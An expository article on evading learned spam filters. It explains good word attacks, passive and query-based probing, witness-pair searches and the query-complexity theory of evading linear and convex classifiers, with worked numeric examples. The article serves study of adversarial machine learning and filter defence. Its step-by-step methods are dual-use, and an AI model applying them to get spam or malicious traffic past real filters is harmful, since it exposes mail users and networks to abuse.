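# Attacking a learned filter with and without queries: how probing reveals which words a classifier weighs most

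## How a word-weighing filter decides, and what an attacker can observe

A spam filter decides which incoming emails to deliver and which to block. Many filters use a linear classifier, which scores a message by adding up one weight for each feature present in it. The filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. Most features are tokens, which are words or other units of text such as a price or part of a web address. Tokens typical of spam have positive weights, and tokens typical of ordinary correspondence have negative ones. Linear classifiers also help detect malware and network intrusions.

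To get a message past such a filter, a sender must lower its score, and one way is to add words with negative weights, known as good words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called this a good word attack and listed it among spammers' most common techniques. The sender seldom knows the weights, so they must either guess which words are good or send test messages and note which ones the filter blocks. Researchers have asked since 2004 how much test messages help and how many an attacker needs.

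### A filter with seven words

An invented filter that assigns weights to seven words illustrates the arithmetic. All other words have a weight of 0. The filter counts each word once, however often it occurs, and its threshold is 0.

| Token | refinance | offer | click | meeting | thursday | attached | thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

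The spam "refinance offer" scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the filter blocks it. Its gap, the distance between its score and the threshold, is 1.2. If the attacker appends the good words "attached thanks", the score drops by only 0.3 to 0.9, and the filter still blocks the message. Appending "meeting thursday" instead lowers the score by 1.3 to −0.1, and the message gets through. Both additions are two words long but only the second works, so the attacker needs to know how large the weights are as well as which ones are negative.

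Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical filtering, thought a spammer's only alternative to adding good tokens was to use fewer bad ones. In the example, cutting "refinance" leaves "offer" at 0.3, which is still enough for the filter to block the message, and the message no longer names its product. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) doubted that anyone could sell mortgages by email without "refinance", "lenders" or "mortgage", to which his own filter assigned spam probabilities of .9612, .9862 and .9995. Disguising a bad word raised its spam probability, from .9848 for "Viagra" to .9998 for "V1agra", because hardly anyone but a spammer writes the second form. A spammer who adds good words instead can leave the sales pitch unchanged.

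### Where the weights come from

Naive Bayes was the most popular kind of spam filter when Lowd and Meek wrote. It starts from a model of how messages arise. Let C be the class of a message (spam or legitimate) and let X₁ to Xₙ record which tokens it contains. The "naive" assumption is that, within a class, the presence of one token carries no information about the presence of another. The joint probability is then a plain product:

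P(X, C) = P(C) × P(X₁ | C) × … × P(Xₙ | C)

Writing this once for spam and once for legitimate mail, and dividing, gives the odds that the message is spam:

P(spam | X) / P(legit | X) = P(spam) / P(legit) × ∏ P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log (P(spam) / P(legit)) + Σ log (P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit))

One more step yields a weight for each token present. Say that a share pᵢ of spam contains token i, and a share qᵢ of legitimate mail does. If the token is present it contributes log(pᵢ/qᵢ) to the sum, and if it is absent it contributes log((1−pᵢ)/(1−qᵢ)). The filter can add up the "absent" terms for the whole vocabulary in advance, as a constant. Each token that does occur then changes the total by

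wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − log((1−pᵢ)/(1−qᵢ))

and that difference is its weight. The constant and the prior odds are the same for every message, so they can move into the threshold. For a token that is rare in both kinds of mail the second logarithm is close to zero, and the weight is roughly the log of how many times more common the token is in spam. On that reading, +0.9 for "refinance" means that the word turns up about 2.5 times as often in spam as in legitimate mail, and −0.8 for "meeting" means that it turns up about 2.2 times as often in legitimate mail.

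Maximum entropy filters, called logistic regression in statistics when there are two classes and yes-or-no features, reach the same form without modeling how messages are generated. They model the odds directly as exp(Σ λᵢXᵢ), with one extra feature that is always present and supplies the constant. The log-odds are therefore Σ λᵢXᵢ, so the filter again has one weight per token and a threshold. Linear support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, also use a weighted sum.

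Naive Bayes and logistic regression differ in how they are trained. Naive Bayes is a generative model, so its weights are chosen to make the training messages as probable as possible, which amounts to counting each token separately in spam and in legitimate mail. Logistic regression is a discriminative model, so it adjusts all the weights together to make the correct labels as probable as possible, given the messages. If "refinance" and "mortgage" nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, while logistic regression can divide the weight between them. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that logistic regression has the lower error given enough data, but that naive Bayes may approach its own, higher error much faster.

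Lowd and Meek trained one filter of each kind on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, with almost 290,000 features. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a figure that is high partly because users mislabelled some messages. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. To compare the weights, Lowd and Meek rescaled them so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. The most negative weight was then −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. An attacker would need eight words at −0.13 to get that median spam past the filter, but only two at −0.63. The average negative weights hardly differed, at −0.024 and −0.023. The more accurate filter was therefore easier to evade with a few strongly weighted words, if the attacker could find them among thousands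 of weak ones.

Working filters depart from the formula in ways that matter to anyone probing them. The filter Graham described in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) gave each token a spam probability between .01 and .99, kept only the fifteen tokens furthest from a neutral .5, and combined those fifteen by Bayes' rule. In log odds this is still a sum, but each token can add or subtract at most about 4.6, and Graham's cutoff of .9 corresponds to a threshold of about 2.2. A mildly good word has no effect if it falls outside the top fifteen, while a very good one lowers the score and can also push a bad token off the list, which removes that token's contribution.

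Filters also differ in how they count repeated words. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), SpamBayes and DSPAM count a token once per message, whereas POPFile counts every occurrence. The seven-word filter counts each word once, so it scores "refinance offer meeting meeting" at 0.4 and blocks it. If it counted every occurrence, the message would score −0.4 and get through.

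### Passive and active attacks

The distinction between guessing and testing comes from John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile project, who presented two attacks on POPFile at the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he recalled that he had called an attack passive when the spammer adds words without getting feedback, and active when the spammer gets feedback after sending the spam. His feedback came from a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Adding random words without feedback achieved almost nothing. With the web bug, he found a small set of words that could get spam through the filter, but he had to send so many messages to a single user that he thought the method impractical.

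Lowd and Meek adopted both terms in 2005, citing the talk. Their passive attacker makes educated guesses about which words are good. Their active attacker sends test messages to the filter and sees whether it labels them as spam. They note that this requires user-level access, so it may not always be possible. Each test message whose result the attacker observes is a query, known in learning theory as a membership query.

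This attack differs from Graham-Cumming's in how the attacker chooses queries. His method added random words to a spam message until some combination got through. Lowd and Meek objected that an attacker whose messages never get through learns very little from them. The seven-word filter shows the same problem on a small scale. There are six ways to add two of its four good words to "refinance offer", and only "meeting thursday" gets the message delivered. The other five versions are all blocked, so the attacker can't tell that their scores range from 0.2 to 0.9. The attacker learns more by starting from "refinance offer meeting", which scores 0.4. Adding "thursday" gets that message delivered and adding "attached" does not, so "thursday" must have a more negative weight than "attached". For this reason, Lowd and Meek built their active attacks on messages close to the threshold.

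In all these attacks, the attacker changes only the message and the filter stays fixed. Researchers now call this evasion. Poisoning means tampering with the training data to shift the filter's weights, although Graham-Cumming's 2006 article uses "poisoning" for both kinds of attack.

### Three levels of feedback

In the passive case, the attacker sends a message and never learns whether the filter blocked it. The quality of the word list therefore depends entirely on what the attacker knew beforehand.

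With label feedback, the attacker learns only whether the filter blocked each message. An attacker can get this feedback by sending messages to their own account behind the target filter, and mail systems can also leak it in other ways, such as through bounce notices. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a companion paper that treats the problem mathematically, assumes this kind of feedback.

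With score feedback, the attacker sees the number behind the decision. Against the seven-word filter, an attacker who sends "refinance offer" and reads 1.2, then sends "refinance offer meeting" and reads 0.4, learns from two queries that "meeting" has a weight of exactly −0.8. If the filter reports a probability p instead, the attacker can recover the log odds as log(p/(1−p)). If the example's scores are log odds, the two messages would come back as 77% and 60%. Rounding can hide differences between scores, however. Scores of 7 and 8 both round to 100%, and Graham remarked of his own filter that few messages ended up in the middle of the range. For blatant spam, a rounded probability may therefore reveal little more than a label until the attacker has brought the message closer to the threshold.

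The current vocabulary is slightly different. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls attacks that use only labels "decision-based" and attacks that use confidence values "score-based". It also sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Query access is separate from knowledge, since a black-box attacker may be able to query the system and a well-informed one may not.

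### What the attacker knows beforehand

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists five things an attacker might know about a filter: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights, and the filter's feedback on sample messages. An attacker who has the weights can read "meeting" and "thursday" from the table and doesn't need queries. Analysts study that case because it shows how badly a filter can do, but Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic because adversaries rarely have perfect knowledge of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and can obtain labels for some queries. Such an attacker can search for a message that gets through, or use the labels to train a surrogate model that imitates the target and plan the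 attack on that.

An attacker may not know which features a filter uses. *Adversarial Learning* assumes in its theory that the attacker can submit any combination of features, but acknowledges that this is an idealization. Many of the filter's 290,000 features came from message headers or were hard to guess, so the experiments limited the attacker to a list of 23,000 dictionary words and, as a starting point, any token in the bodies of two sample messages. Biggio and colleagues advise defenders not to rely on the attacker's ignorance of the features, because such details may not stay secret. They note that analysts often assume the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features.

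The other assumption in *Adversarial Learning* is that the attacker has the two sample messages, one that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. A spammer can easily get both, having already had spam blocked and being able to write an ordinary email. For the seven-word filter, "refinance offer" and "meeting thursday" would work.

An attacker can use public text as a partial substitute for the filter's training data. For their passive attacks, Lowd and Meek compared word frequencies in Reuters news articles, the British National Corpus (a large sample of written and spoken English) and 1992 Usenet postings with those in a public archive of spam from April 2004. The ratio of a word's two frequencies closely resembles its naive Bayes weight with the sign reversed. Lowd and Meek point out that anyone with the filter's exact training data and configuration could compute its weights exactly,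 without sending any queries.

Public text works less well if every user has a separate filter, as Graham wanted. He received a lot of mail containing the word "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam that did, so the word acted as "a kind of password" in his filter. In December 2002 he argued that spammers had no way of discovering such words. In *spam classification breaker*, a reply on a Python mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had looked at the uncommon words appearing near his own email address online, and that around 40% of them were "pure ham", words his filter associated only with legitimate mail. He found the approach practical, though less effective than his web bug. One programmer with years of public postings is weak evidence about mail users in general, but his test shows that such words could sometimes be found in public text.

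Training a separate filter on each user's mail also limits what an attacker can learn from queries, because results from a test account apply mainly to that account. With a global filter, those results hold for every mailbox it protects. Lowd and Meek trained one global filter for all Hotmail users because each user had labelled too few messages to support a personal one.

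## Theory: how many queries it takes to evade a linear classifier

With seven words, an attacker could test all 128 possible messages and keep the best one that gets through. With 290,000 features, there are too many possible messages to test, so the theoretical question is how fast the number of queries grows with the number of features. In 2005, Lowd and Meek set up a framework for answering this question and named the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

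### The attacker's problem

The attacker has a preferred message, the one they would send if there were no filter. They also have the blocked and delivered sample messages described earlier, and they can query any message to learn whether the filter blocks it. The blocked sample can be the preferred message itself. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) adopt this simplification in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, but note that it makes the attacker less covert, because the queries then reveal what the attacker wants to send.

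A cost function measures how far each message departs from the preferred one. Lowd and Meek use linear cost functions:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message, xᵢᵃ is its value in the preferred message, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. A spammer might assign a high cost to deleting the product's name and a low cost to adding an unrelated word. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost function is uniform, and the adversarial cost is the number of words added or deleted. For example, if a spammer would prefer to send "refinance offer", sending "refinance offer meeting thursday" has a cost of 2.

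The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any message that the filter delivers. For "refinance offer" and the seven-word filter, the MAC is 2. The score has to fall by 1.2, and the most useful single change, deleting "refinance", lowers it by only 0.9.

A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable if some algorithm can use a polynomial number of queries to find a message whose cost equals the MAC, for every classifier in the set and every cost function under consideration. "Polynomial" means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the algorithm can only guarantee a message that costs at most k times the MAC, the set is ACRE k-learnable. For example, an attacker facing a 2-learnable filter can always find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

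Lowd and Meek measure the problem's size by the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two sample messages. The digits matter because a search by repeated doubling takes longer when some weights are extremely large or small. Nelson and colleagues object that it is unclear why a classifier's description length should affect how hard the classifier is to evade, and that this length is not well defined for some classifiers. They instead use the number of features and the number of binary search steps.

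Polynomial growth is a loose standard in either version of the definition. A method that needs n² queries for n words would need 529 million for the 23,000 dictionary words in Lowd and Meek's experiments. The definition also counts all queries equally, whether or not they are flagged.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the cost function and the type of classifier. If every message has the same cost, the attacker needs no queries, because they can send the delivered sample they already have. But if a filter delivers only two messages in the whole space and the attacker has the higher-cost one, Lowd and Meek point out that only a lucky guess or an exponential search will find the other. A short Boolean formula can describe such a filter, so classifiers of that general kind, which are less regular than linear ones, are not ACRE learnable under most interesting cost functions.

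### Evading a filter and learning it

An attacker who wants one message that gets past the filter with few changes doesn't need to learn most of the classifier. Learning theorists have mostly studied how to identify the whole classifier, which can take an enormous number of queries when the features are yes-or-no.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on the signs of the weights. If every weight is 0 or 1, a number of queries proportional to n is enough, according to the survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017). If weights can also be −1, the number rises to nearly 2ⁿ. Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty (2014) conclude in *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* that a learner can then do essentially no better than test every combination.

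For example, suppose three words have weights +1, −1 and +1, and the threshold is 1.5. The filter blocks only the message that contains the first and third words but not the second. Other choices of sign and threshold single out other messages. A learner who knows only that one of the eight combinations is blocked may have to test seven of them, and each further word doubles the number of combinations. An attacker in the ACRE framework avoids this search by starting with a blocked message. Lowd and Meek's method then changes one word at a time and recovers the rule in n queries, one for each word. The method applies to rules like this one, which block a message only when every condition holds.

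A starting pair doesn't always help so much. Suppose a filter gives four words a weight of 1 each and has a threshold of 2.4, so it blocks any message with three or more of them. If the weights of two words are raised to 1.25, the filter also blocks the message made of just those two words, which now scores 2.5. It still delivers every other two-word message, since those score at most 2.25. There are six ways to choose the two words, which gives six variants plus the original. These seven filters differ only on two-word messages, and a query that shows one being delivered rules out only one variant, so telling the filters apart can take six queries. The starting messages may add nothing, since all seven filters block the four-word message and deliver the empty one.

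In *Learning Read-Once Functions Using Subcube Identity Queries*, Chistikov and Voronenko (2010) used this construction to prove that identifying a linear classifier over n yes-or-no features can take at least as many queries as there are ways to choose half of the features. That is 184,756 queries for 20 words and about 138 billion for 40.

Evading the same filters takes only one query. Suppose the attacker knows the filter is one of the seven and wants to send all four words. Every three-word message is blocked, so the attacker must drop at least two words. The attacker tests any pair. If the filter delivers it, the attacker is done, and if not, every other pair will get through. One query is also enough in the 20-word version, where the attacker keeps ten words.

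Exact identification is also a demanding standard. A learner who assumed the original version of the 20-word filter would be wrong about at most one message out of 1,048,576. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider an attacker who accepts a small average error. They prove that if the defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, the attacker can efficiently learn an imitation from the filter's decisions, with as small an error as the attacker chooses. This is because the filter is itself a classifier of the type the learning algorithm can learn, so a perfect imitation exists, and the algorithm approaches it as the examples accumulate.

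That error is an average over the kind of messages the attacker observed. A spam message padded to score just under the threshold is unusual, so an imitation of the filter that is almost always right could still misclassify it. In the ACRE framework, the attacker must find a message that the filter delivers.

Being able to make up queries also helps with learning. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) explains that in ordinary active learning the learner can ask only about examples drawn beforehand, whereas a membership query can be about any point. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) gives an example with n points on a convex curve, where a linear classifier can single out any one of them. A learner restricted to those points may have to ask about nearly all of them, while one that can make up new points can need exponentially fewer queries.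 Researchers have often considered made-up queries impractical because the inputs can be unnatural or hard to interpret, but this is less of a problem with a spam filter, which will label even a meaningless string of words.

### Finding a witness pair

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for continuous features and their good word attacks both begin by looking for a witness pair, two messages that differ in one word but that the filter classifies differently. The search starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks. It changes one into the other a word at a time and queries the filter after each change. The filter's classification must change at some step, and the messages just before and after that step are a witness pair.

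In the version from Lowd and Meek's good word paper, the attacker starts with the legitimate message, deletes the words that aren't in the spam, and then adds the spam's words. If the legitimate message is "meeting thursday attached thanks" and the spam is "refinance offer", the search could go as follows.

| Query | Change | Message | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete "meeting" | thursday attached thanks | −0.8 | delivered |
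| 2 | delete "thursday" | attached thanks | −0.3 | delivered |
| 3 | delete "attached" | thanks | −0.1 | delivered |
| 4 | delete "thanks" | (empty) | 0 | delivered |
| 5 | add "offer" | offer | 0.3 | blocked |

The attacker sees only the last column. After five queries they have a witness pair, consisting of the empty message and "offer". The pair proves that "offer" has a positive weight, because the messages differ only in that word. It also gives the attacker two messages near the threshold. The gaps in a witness pair always add up to the size of the weight that separates the messages, here 0 + 0.3.

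The size of the gap depends on the order of the changes. If the attacker had added "refinance" before "offer", the blocked message in the pair would have been "refinance", with a gap of 0.9. No good word in this filter could close that gap alone. By contrast, adding either "meeting" or "thursday" to "offer" gets it delivered. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that the search might stop at the word with the largest weight. They found this rare in practice, especially with many features, and suggest restarting from another pair of messages if it happens.

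The search needs at most one query for each word that differs between the two samples, which is six here. A binary search along the same path would find the same pair in three queries. The attacker would test "thanks", halfway along, and see it delivered, then test "offer" and see it blocked, then test the empty message between them.

### Continuous features

A continuous feature, such as a measurement of network traffic, can take any numerical value. Lowd and Meek showed that linear classifiers with such features are ACRE (1+ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, so an attacker can choose any small positive ε and find a message that costs at most 1+ε times the MAC. The attacker first estimates the weights, then uses them to choose which feature to change.

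Suppose a classifier has two features, with weights of 4 and 1, and a threshold of 10. The attacker's preferred point is (3, 2), which scores 4×3 + 1×2 = 14. This is 4 above the threshold, so the filter blocks it. The attacker's cost is 2 for each unit of change in the first feature and 1 for each unit in the second. The attacker knows these costs and that the filter delivers (0, 0), but not the weights, threshold or scores.

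The attacker begins by changing the first feature of (3, 2) to 0. The filter delivers (0, 2), so the two points form a witness pair, and the first weight must be positive. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number wouldn't change any decision, so the attacker can learn only the ratios between weights from the labels. The attacker can therefore treat the first weight as 1 and measure the other weights and the threshold relative to it.

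The attacker now holds the second feature at 2 and uses binary search on the first feature to find the boundary. The filter delivers the point when the first feature is 1.5, blocks it at 2.25 and delivers it at 1.875, and the search converges on 2. The attacker then lowers the first feature by one unit, which gives a point near (1, 2). Because the first weight is 1 by definition, the gap at this point is also about 1 in the attacker's units.

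From there the attacker increases the second feature until the answer changes. The filter still delivers the point after increases of 1, 2 and 4 but blocks it after an increase of 8. A binary search between 4 and 8 converges on 4. Changing the second feature by 4 units therefore has the same effect as changing the first by 1, so the second weight is a quarter of the first. With more features, the attacker repeats this line search for each one, in both directions because a weight may be negative.

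The error in each estimated weight comes from two measurements, the gap at the starting point and the distance to the boundary. The algorithm measures each to within a factor of 1+ε/4, so the combined error is at most (1+ε/4)², which is less than 1+ε for any ε below 8. Each binary search step halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and the logarithm of the ratio between the weights.

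The line search would never end for a feature with a weight of 0, so the algorithm uses the costs to decide when to stop. In the example, the second feature costs half as much to change as the first, so it is worth using only if its weight is at least half as large. A weight that large would close the gap of 1 within two units. The filter delivers both (1, 0) and (1, 4), so the attacker can treat the second weight as 0 without measuring it.

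Once the attacker knows the weights, the best plan is to change a single feature. Let dᵢ be the size of the change to feature i, and let r be the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, among all the features. Then

reduction in score ≤ Σ |wᵢ| dᵢ = Σ (|wᵢ|/aᵢ) × aᵢdᵢ ≤ r × total cost

The reduction must be at least as large as the gap, so no plan can cost less than the gap divided by r. Changing only the feature with the highest ratio costs exactly that much. In the example, the ratio is 4/2 = 2 for the first feature and 1/1 = 1 for the second. Lowering the first feature by 1 unit closes the gap of 4 at a cost of 2, while lowering the second by 4 units costs 4. Closing half of the gap with each costs 3. The attacker therefore moves from (3, 2) to (2, 2), which scores exactly 10 and gets through.

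The attacker works with estimated weights, so might choose a feature whose true ratio is slightly below the best. The loss is small because the estimates are close. A final line search from the preferred point finds how far to move the chosen feature.

A filter that counts every occurrence of a word, as POPFile does, comes close to this case. The attacker can then pad a message most efficiently by repeating the one word that lowers the score most for its cost. If the filter counts each word only once, the attacker needs a new good word each time to lower the score further.

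Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues report in *Classifier Evasion* that learning the weights of a linear classifier with continuous features has the same query complexity as evading it, but that direct search, which does not recover the weights, can use fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

### Deciding which words matter

The line searches depend on changing a feature by small amounts. A Boolean feature only records whether a word is in the message, so the score moves in jumps. In the seven-word filter, "thanks" has a weight of −0.1, so adding it changes the filter's answer only if the message was blocked with a score of 0.1 or less. For example, "offer attached" scores 0.1, and adding "thanks" brings it down to 0, so the filter delivers it. An attacker who doesn't know the weights has to find such a message before "thanks" has any visible effect.

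Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a witness pair exists for a given feature is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and one exists only if P = NP. Their proof starts from another problem known to be NP-complete, subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

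This becomes a question about a filter if each number is the weight of one word and the target is the threshold. The filter also has one extra word with a weight between 0 and 1, say 0.5. The other weights are whole numbers, so every message without the extra word has a whole-number score. Adding the extra word can push such a message over the threshold only if its score equaled the threshold. The extra word therefore has a witness pair exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target.

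Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 9, and an extra word has weight 0.5. If the threshold is 8, a message containing the first two words scores 8 and gets through, but adding the extra word raises the score to 8.5, so the filter blocks it. If the threshold is 10, the closest scores the three words can produce are 9 below it and 12 above it, so adding the extra word never changes the filter's decision, even though its weight isn't 0.

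With three numbers the answer is easy to find by hand, but the number of combinations doubles with each added word. The person solving the subset sum problem builds the filter and knows every weight, yet it is still hard to compute whether the last word can ever matter. Once someone has found a witness pair, two queries are enough to confirm it. The theorem therefore shows that the computation is hard but doesn't give a minimum number of queries, whereas Chistikov and Voronenko's lower bound gives one that would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

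Neither result is a serious problem for an attacker. A word that never changes the filter's decision is useless to a spammer, and one that changes it only in rare combinations is seldom worth looking for. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for Boolean features does not try to determine the sign of every weight.

### Trading two changes for one

The algorithm starts from the legitimate sample and represents it as a list of changes to the preferred message. It then shortens the list by undoing a change if the filter still delivers the message without it, or by replacing two changes with one new change if the filter delivers the result. Every successful step lowers the uniform cost by 1. The search stops when neither kind of step produces a message the filter delivers.

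For the seven-word filter, compared with "refinance offer", the message "meeting thursday attached thanks" has six changes, two deletions and four additions. It scores −1.6. The attacker tries to undo each change in turn:

- Restoring "refinance" raises the score to −0.7. The filter delivers the message, so the word stays in.
- Restoring "offer" raises it to −0.4, and that word stays in too.
- Taking out "meeting" would raise it to 0.4 and taking out "thursday" would raise it to 0.1. The filter blocks both versions, so the attacker keeps both words.
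- Taking out "attached" and then "thanks" raises it to −0.2 and then −0.1. The filter delivers both versions, so the attacker drops both words.

After six queries, the attacker has reduced the message to "refinance offer meeting thursday". With five more, the attacker finds that no single change can replace "meeting" and "thursday" together. The attacker has reached the MAC of 2 without learning the size of any weight.

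Other messages also have a cost of 2 here, including the empty message, which the attacker gets by deleting both words of the sales pitch. Under a uniform cost function it is as good as the padded advertisement, though a spammer would prefer the advertisement. A linear cost function that assigns a high cost to changing "refinance" would fix this, but Lowd and Meek's guarantee for Boolean features covers only uniform costs. Their argument requires that replacing two changes with one always lowers the total cost, and with unequal costs the new change could cost more than the two it replaces.

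Lowd and Meek proved that the search always ends within twice the MAC. In their proof, a change's worth is the amount by which it lowers the score, and G is the gap of the preferred message, so a set of changes gets the message through if its total worth is at least G. If the smallest such set has k changes, their average worth is at least G/k, so the best of them is worth at least G/k.

Now suppose that the search has reached a solution with 2k or more changes, none of them shared with the cheapest one. Let S be their total worth, which is also at least G. These changes form at least k pairs, so the weakest pair is worth at most S/k. Replacing that pair with the best change from the cheapest solution leaves a total worth of at least

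S − S/k + G/k

Since S is at least G, this total is also at least G. The filter would deliver the new message, so the search can't stop yet. If the two solutions share some changes, the same reasoning applies to the changes they don't share. When the search stops, its solution therefore has fewer than 2k changes, a slightly better bound than the factor of 2 in the theorem.

The search can still miss the optimum. Suppose five changes are available, which alter the score by −5, −5, −4, −3 and −3, and the attacker needs a total of −10. The two strongest changes are enough, but the search may arrive at −4, −3 and −3 instead. Undoing any one of these leaves a total of −7 at best. Replacing the two −3s with a −5 gives −9, and replacing the −4 and a −3 with a −5 gives −8. The filter blocks all of these versions, so the search stops at three changes instead of two.

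Whether this happens depends on the order of the tests. An attacker who starts with all five changes has a total of −20. If they first undo the two changes worth −5, the filter still delivers the message at −10, but the search is stuck with the other three. If they first undo the two changes worth −3 and then the one worth −4, they keep only the two worth −5, which is the best solution. They can't see the numbers, so they can't tell which order is better, but they can repeat the search in a different order or from another legitimate email. Three changes is the worst possible outcome when two suffice, and in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment the results were usually much closer to the MAC.

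The number of queries is polynomial, but the simple version of the algorithm makes more queries than necessary because it tests every pair of changes against every possible replacement. With 100 changes and 23,000 candidate words, one pass covers 4,950 pairs and takes about 114 million queries. Lowd and Meek therefore group the changes into 50 pairs once and test only those, which reduces a pass to about 1.15 million queries. The proof still holds because it relies only on at least one pair being average or worse, which must be true of these pairs. If the number of changes is odd, a second grouping that leaves out a different change preserves the guarantee. The algorithm also remembers failed tests and doesn't repeat them.

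### Assumptions behind the guarantees

All of these algorithms assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. They also assume that the filter is linear, always gives the same answer to the same query, and doesn't change during the attack. Nelson and colleagues make similar assumptions for a wider family of classifiers in order to study a worst-case attacker, but accept that these assumptions may not hold in every real setting.

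This choice affects what the results mean for a defender. An algorithm that succeeds under generous assumptions may fail for a real spammer who has less to work with. A proof that even this well-equipped attacker needs an enormous number of queries would be much more reassuring, because it would also cover weaker attackers. *Classifier Evasion* describes such lower bounds as significant evidence of security. Lowd and Meek's theorems for linear classifiers instead show that a capable attacker can succeed, but not how many queries an ordinary spammer would need.

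The assumption about features is doubtful even if the attacker knows all of them. Different emails can have identical features, and some combinations of features don't correspond to any email. The witness search above passes through an empty message with a score of 0, but a real email with no text still has headers. If the filter assigns weights to those headers, they contribute to the score of every test message, and the attacker may be unable to remove that contribution.

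Random answers would undermine the reasoning from witness pairs. Suppose that an attacker deletes "click", which has a weight of +0.3, from a message that the filter had delivered. The score falls, so a deterministic filter would deliver the new message as well. If a randomized filter blocks it by chance, the attacker has what looks like a witness pair and wrongly concludes that "click" is a good word. Repeating each query would reveal such errors but would require more queries. *Classifier Evasion* reports no known proof that randomized filters are harder to evade in general.

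Retraining can shift the filter's weights between queries, or between the last query and the spam run that follows. Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today would be of any use tomorrow. A defender who retrains the filter on the attacker's queries and labels them all as spam, including harmless ones such as "attached thanks", also risks blocking legitimate mail that contains those words.

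## Theory: how the query count changes with the feedback, the goal and the classifier

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker estimates all the weights just to choose one feature to change. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, developed a search that skips those estimates. They call the attacker's problem near-optimal evasion. The goal is still to find a delivered point whose cost is at most 1+ε times the MAC.

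Their methods also work on some nonlinear classifiers. They need either the blocked points or the delivered points to form a convex region, where a straight line between any two points stays inside the region. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so both of its regions are convex. An intrusion detector that delivers only traffic inside a sphere around normal behavior has a convex delivered region, but its blocked region isn't convex.

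### Searching without measuring the weights

If the blocked region is convex, the attacker can use multi-line search, which starts at the preferred point and searches up and down along each feature. The attacker picks a cost C and tests the point at that cost in each direction. The MAC is at most C if the filter delivers any of these points, and at least C if it blocks them all.

The second conclusion covers points that the attacker never tested, such as those that change several features at once. It holds because a linear (L1) cost function adds up the costs of the separate changes, so the points that cost at most C form a diamond whose corners are the tested points. The earlier two-feature classifier had weights of 4 and 1, a threshold of 10, a preferred point of (3, 2), and costs of 2 and 1 per unit of change. At a cost of 2, the corners are (2, 2), (4, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The point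 (2.5, 1) also costs 2 and lies halfway between (2, 2) and (3, 0). If the blocked region is convex and contains both corners, it must also contain (2.5, 1). The same reasoning covers the rest of the diamond.

The delivered sample (0, 0) has an adversarial cost of 8, so the MAC is at most 8. If the attacker also knows that the MAC is at least 1, the search could begin as follows.

| Cost tested | Points tried | Answers | MAC lies between |
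|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | (4.41, 2), (1.59, 2) | blocked, delivered | 1 and 2.83 |
| 1.68 | (2.16, 2), (3, 3.68), (3, 0.32) | all blocked | 1.68 and 2.83 |
| 2.18 | (1.91, 2) | delivered | 1.68 and 2.18 |

The attacker stops testing a cost as soon as one point gets through. They can also drop any direction that the filter blocked at that cost, because every point between the blocked point and the preferred point must be blocked too, so raising the first feature doesn't appear after the first row. After six queries, the attacker still doesn't know the second feature's weight but has a point that costs 2.18, compared with the true MAC of 2.

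### How many queries the search needs

Two numbers determine the query count. D is the number of features. L is the number of binary search steps needed to bring the upper and lower bounds on the MAC within a factor of 1+ε of each other:

L = ⌈log₂(log₂(upper bound / lower bound) / log₂(1+ε))⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The formula has two logarithms because the attacker tests the geometric mean of the bounds, so each step replaces their ratio with its square root. A starting ratio of 1,024 falls to 32, 5.66, 2.38, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and 1.06. For ε = 0.1 the ratio must be at most 1.1, which takes seven steps, so L is 7.

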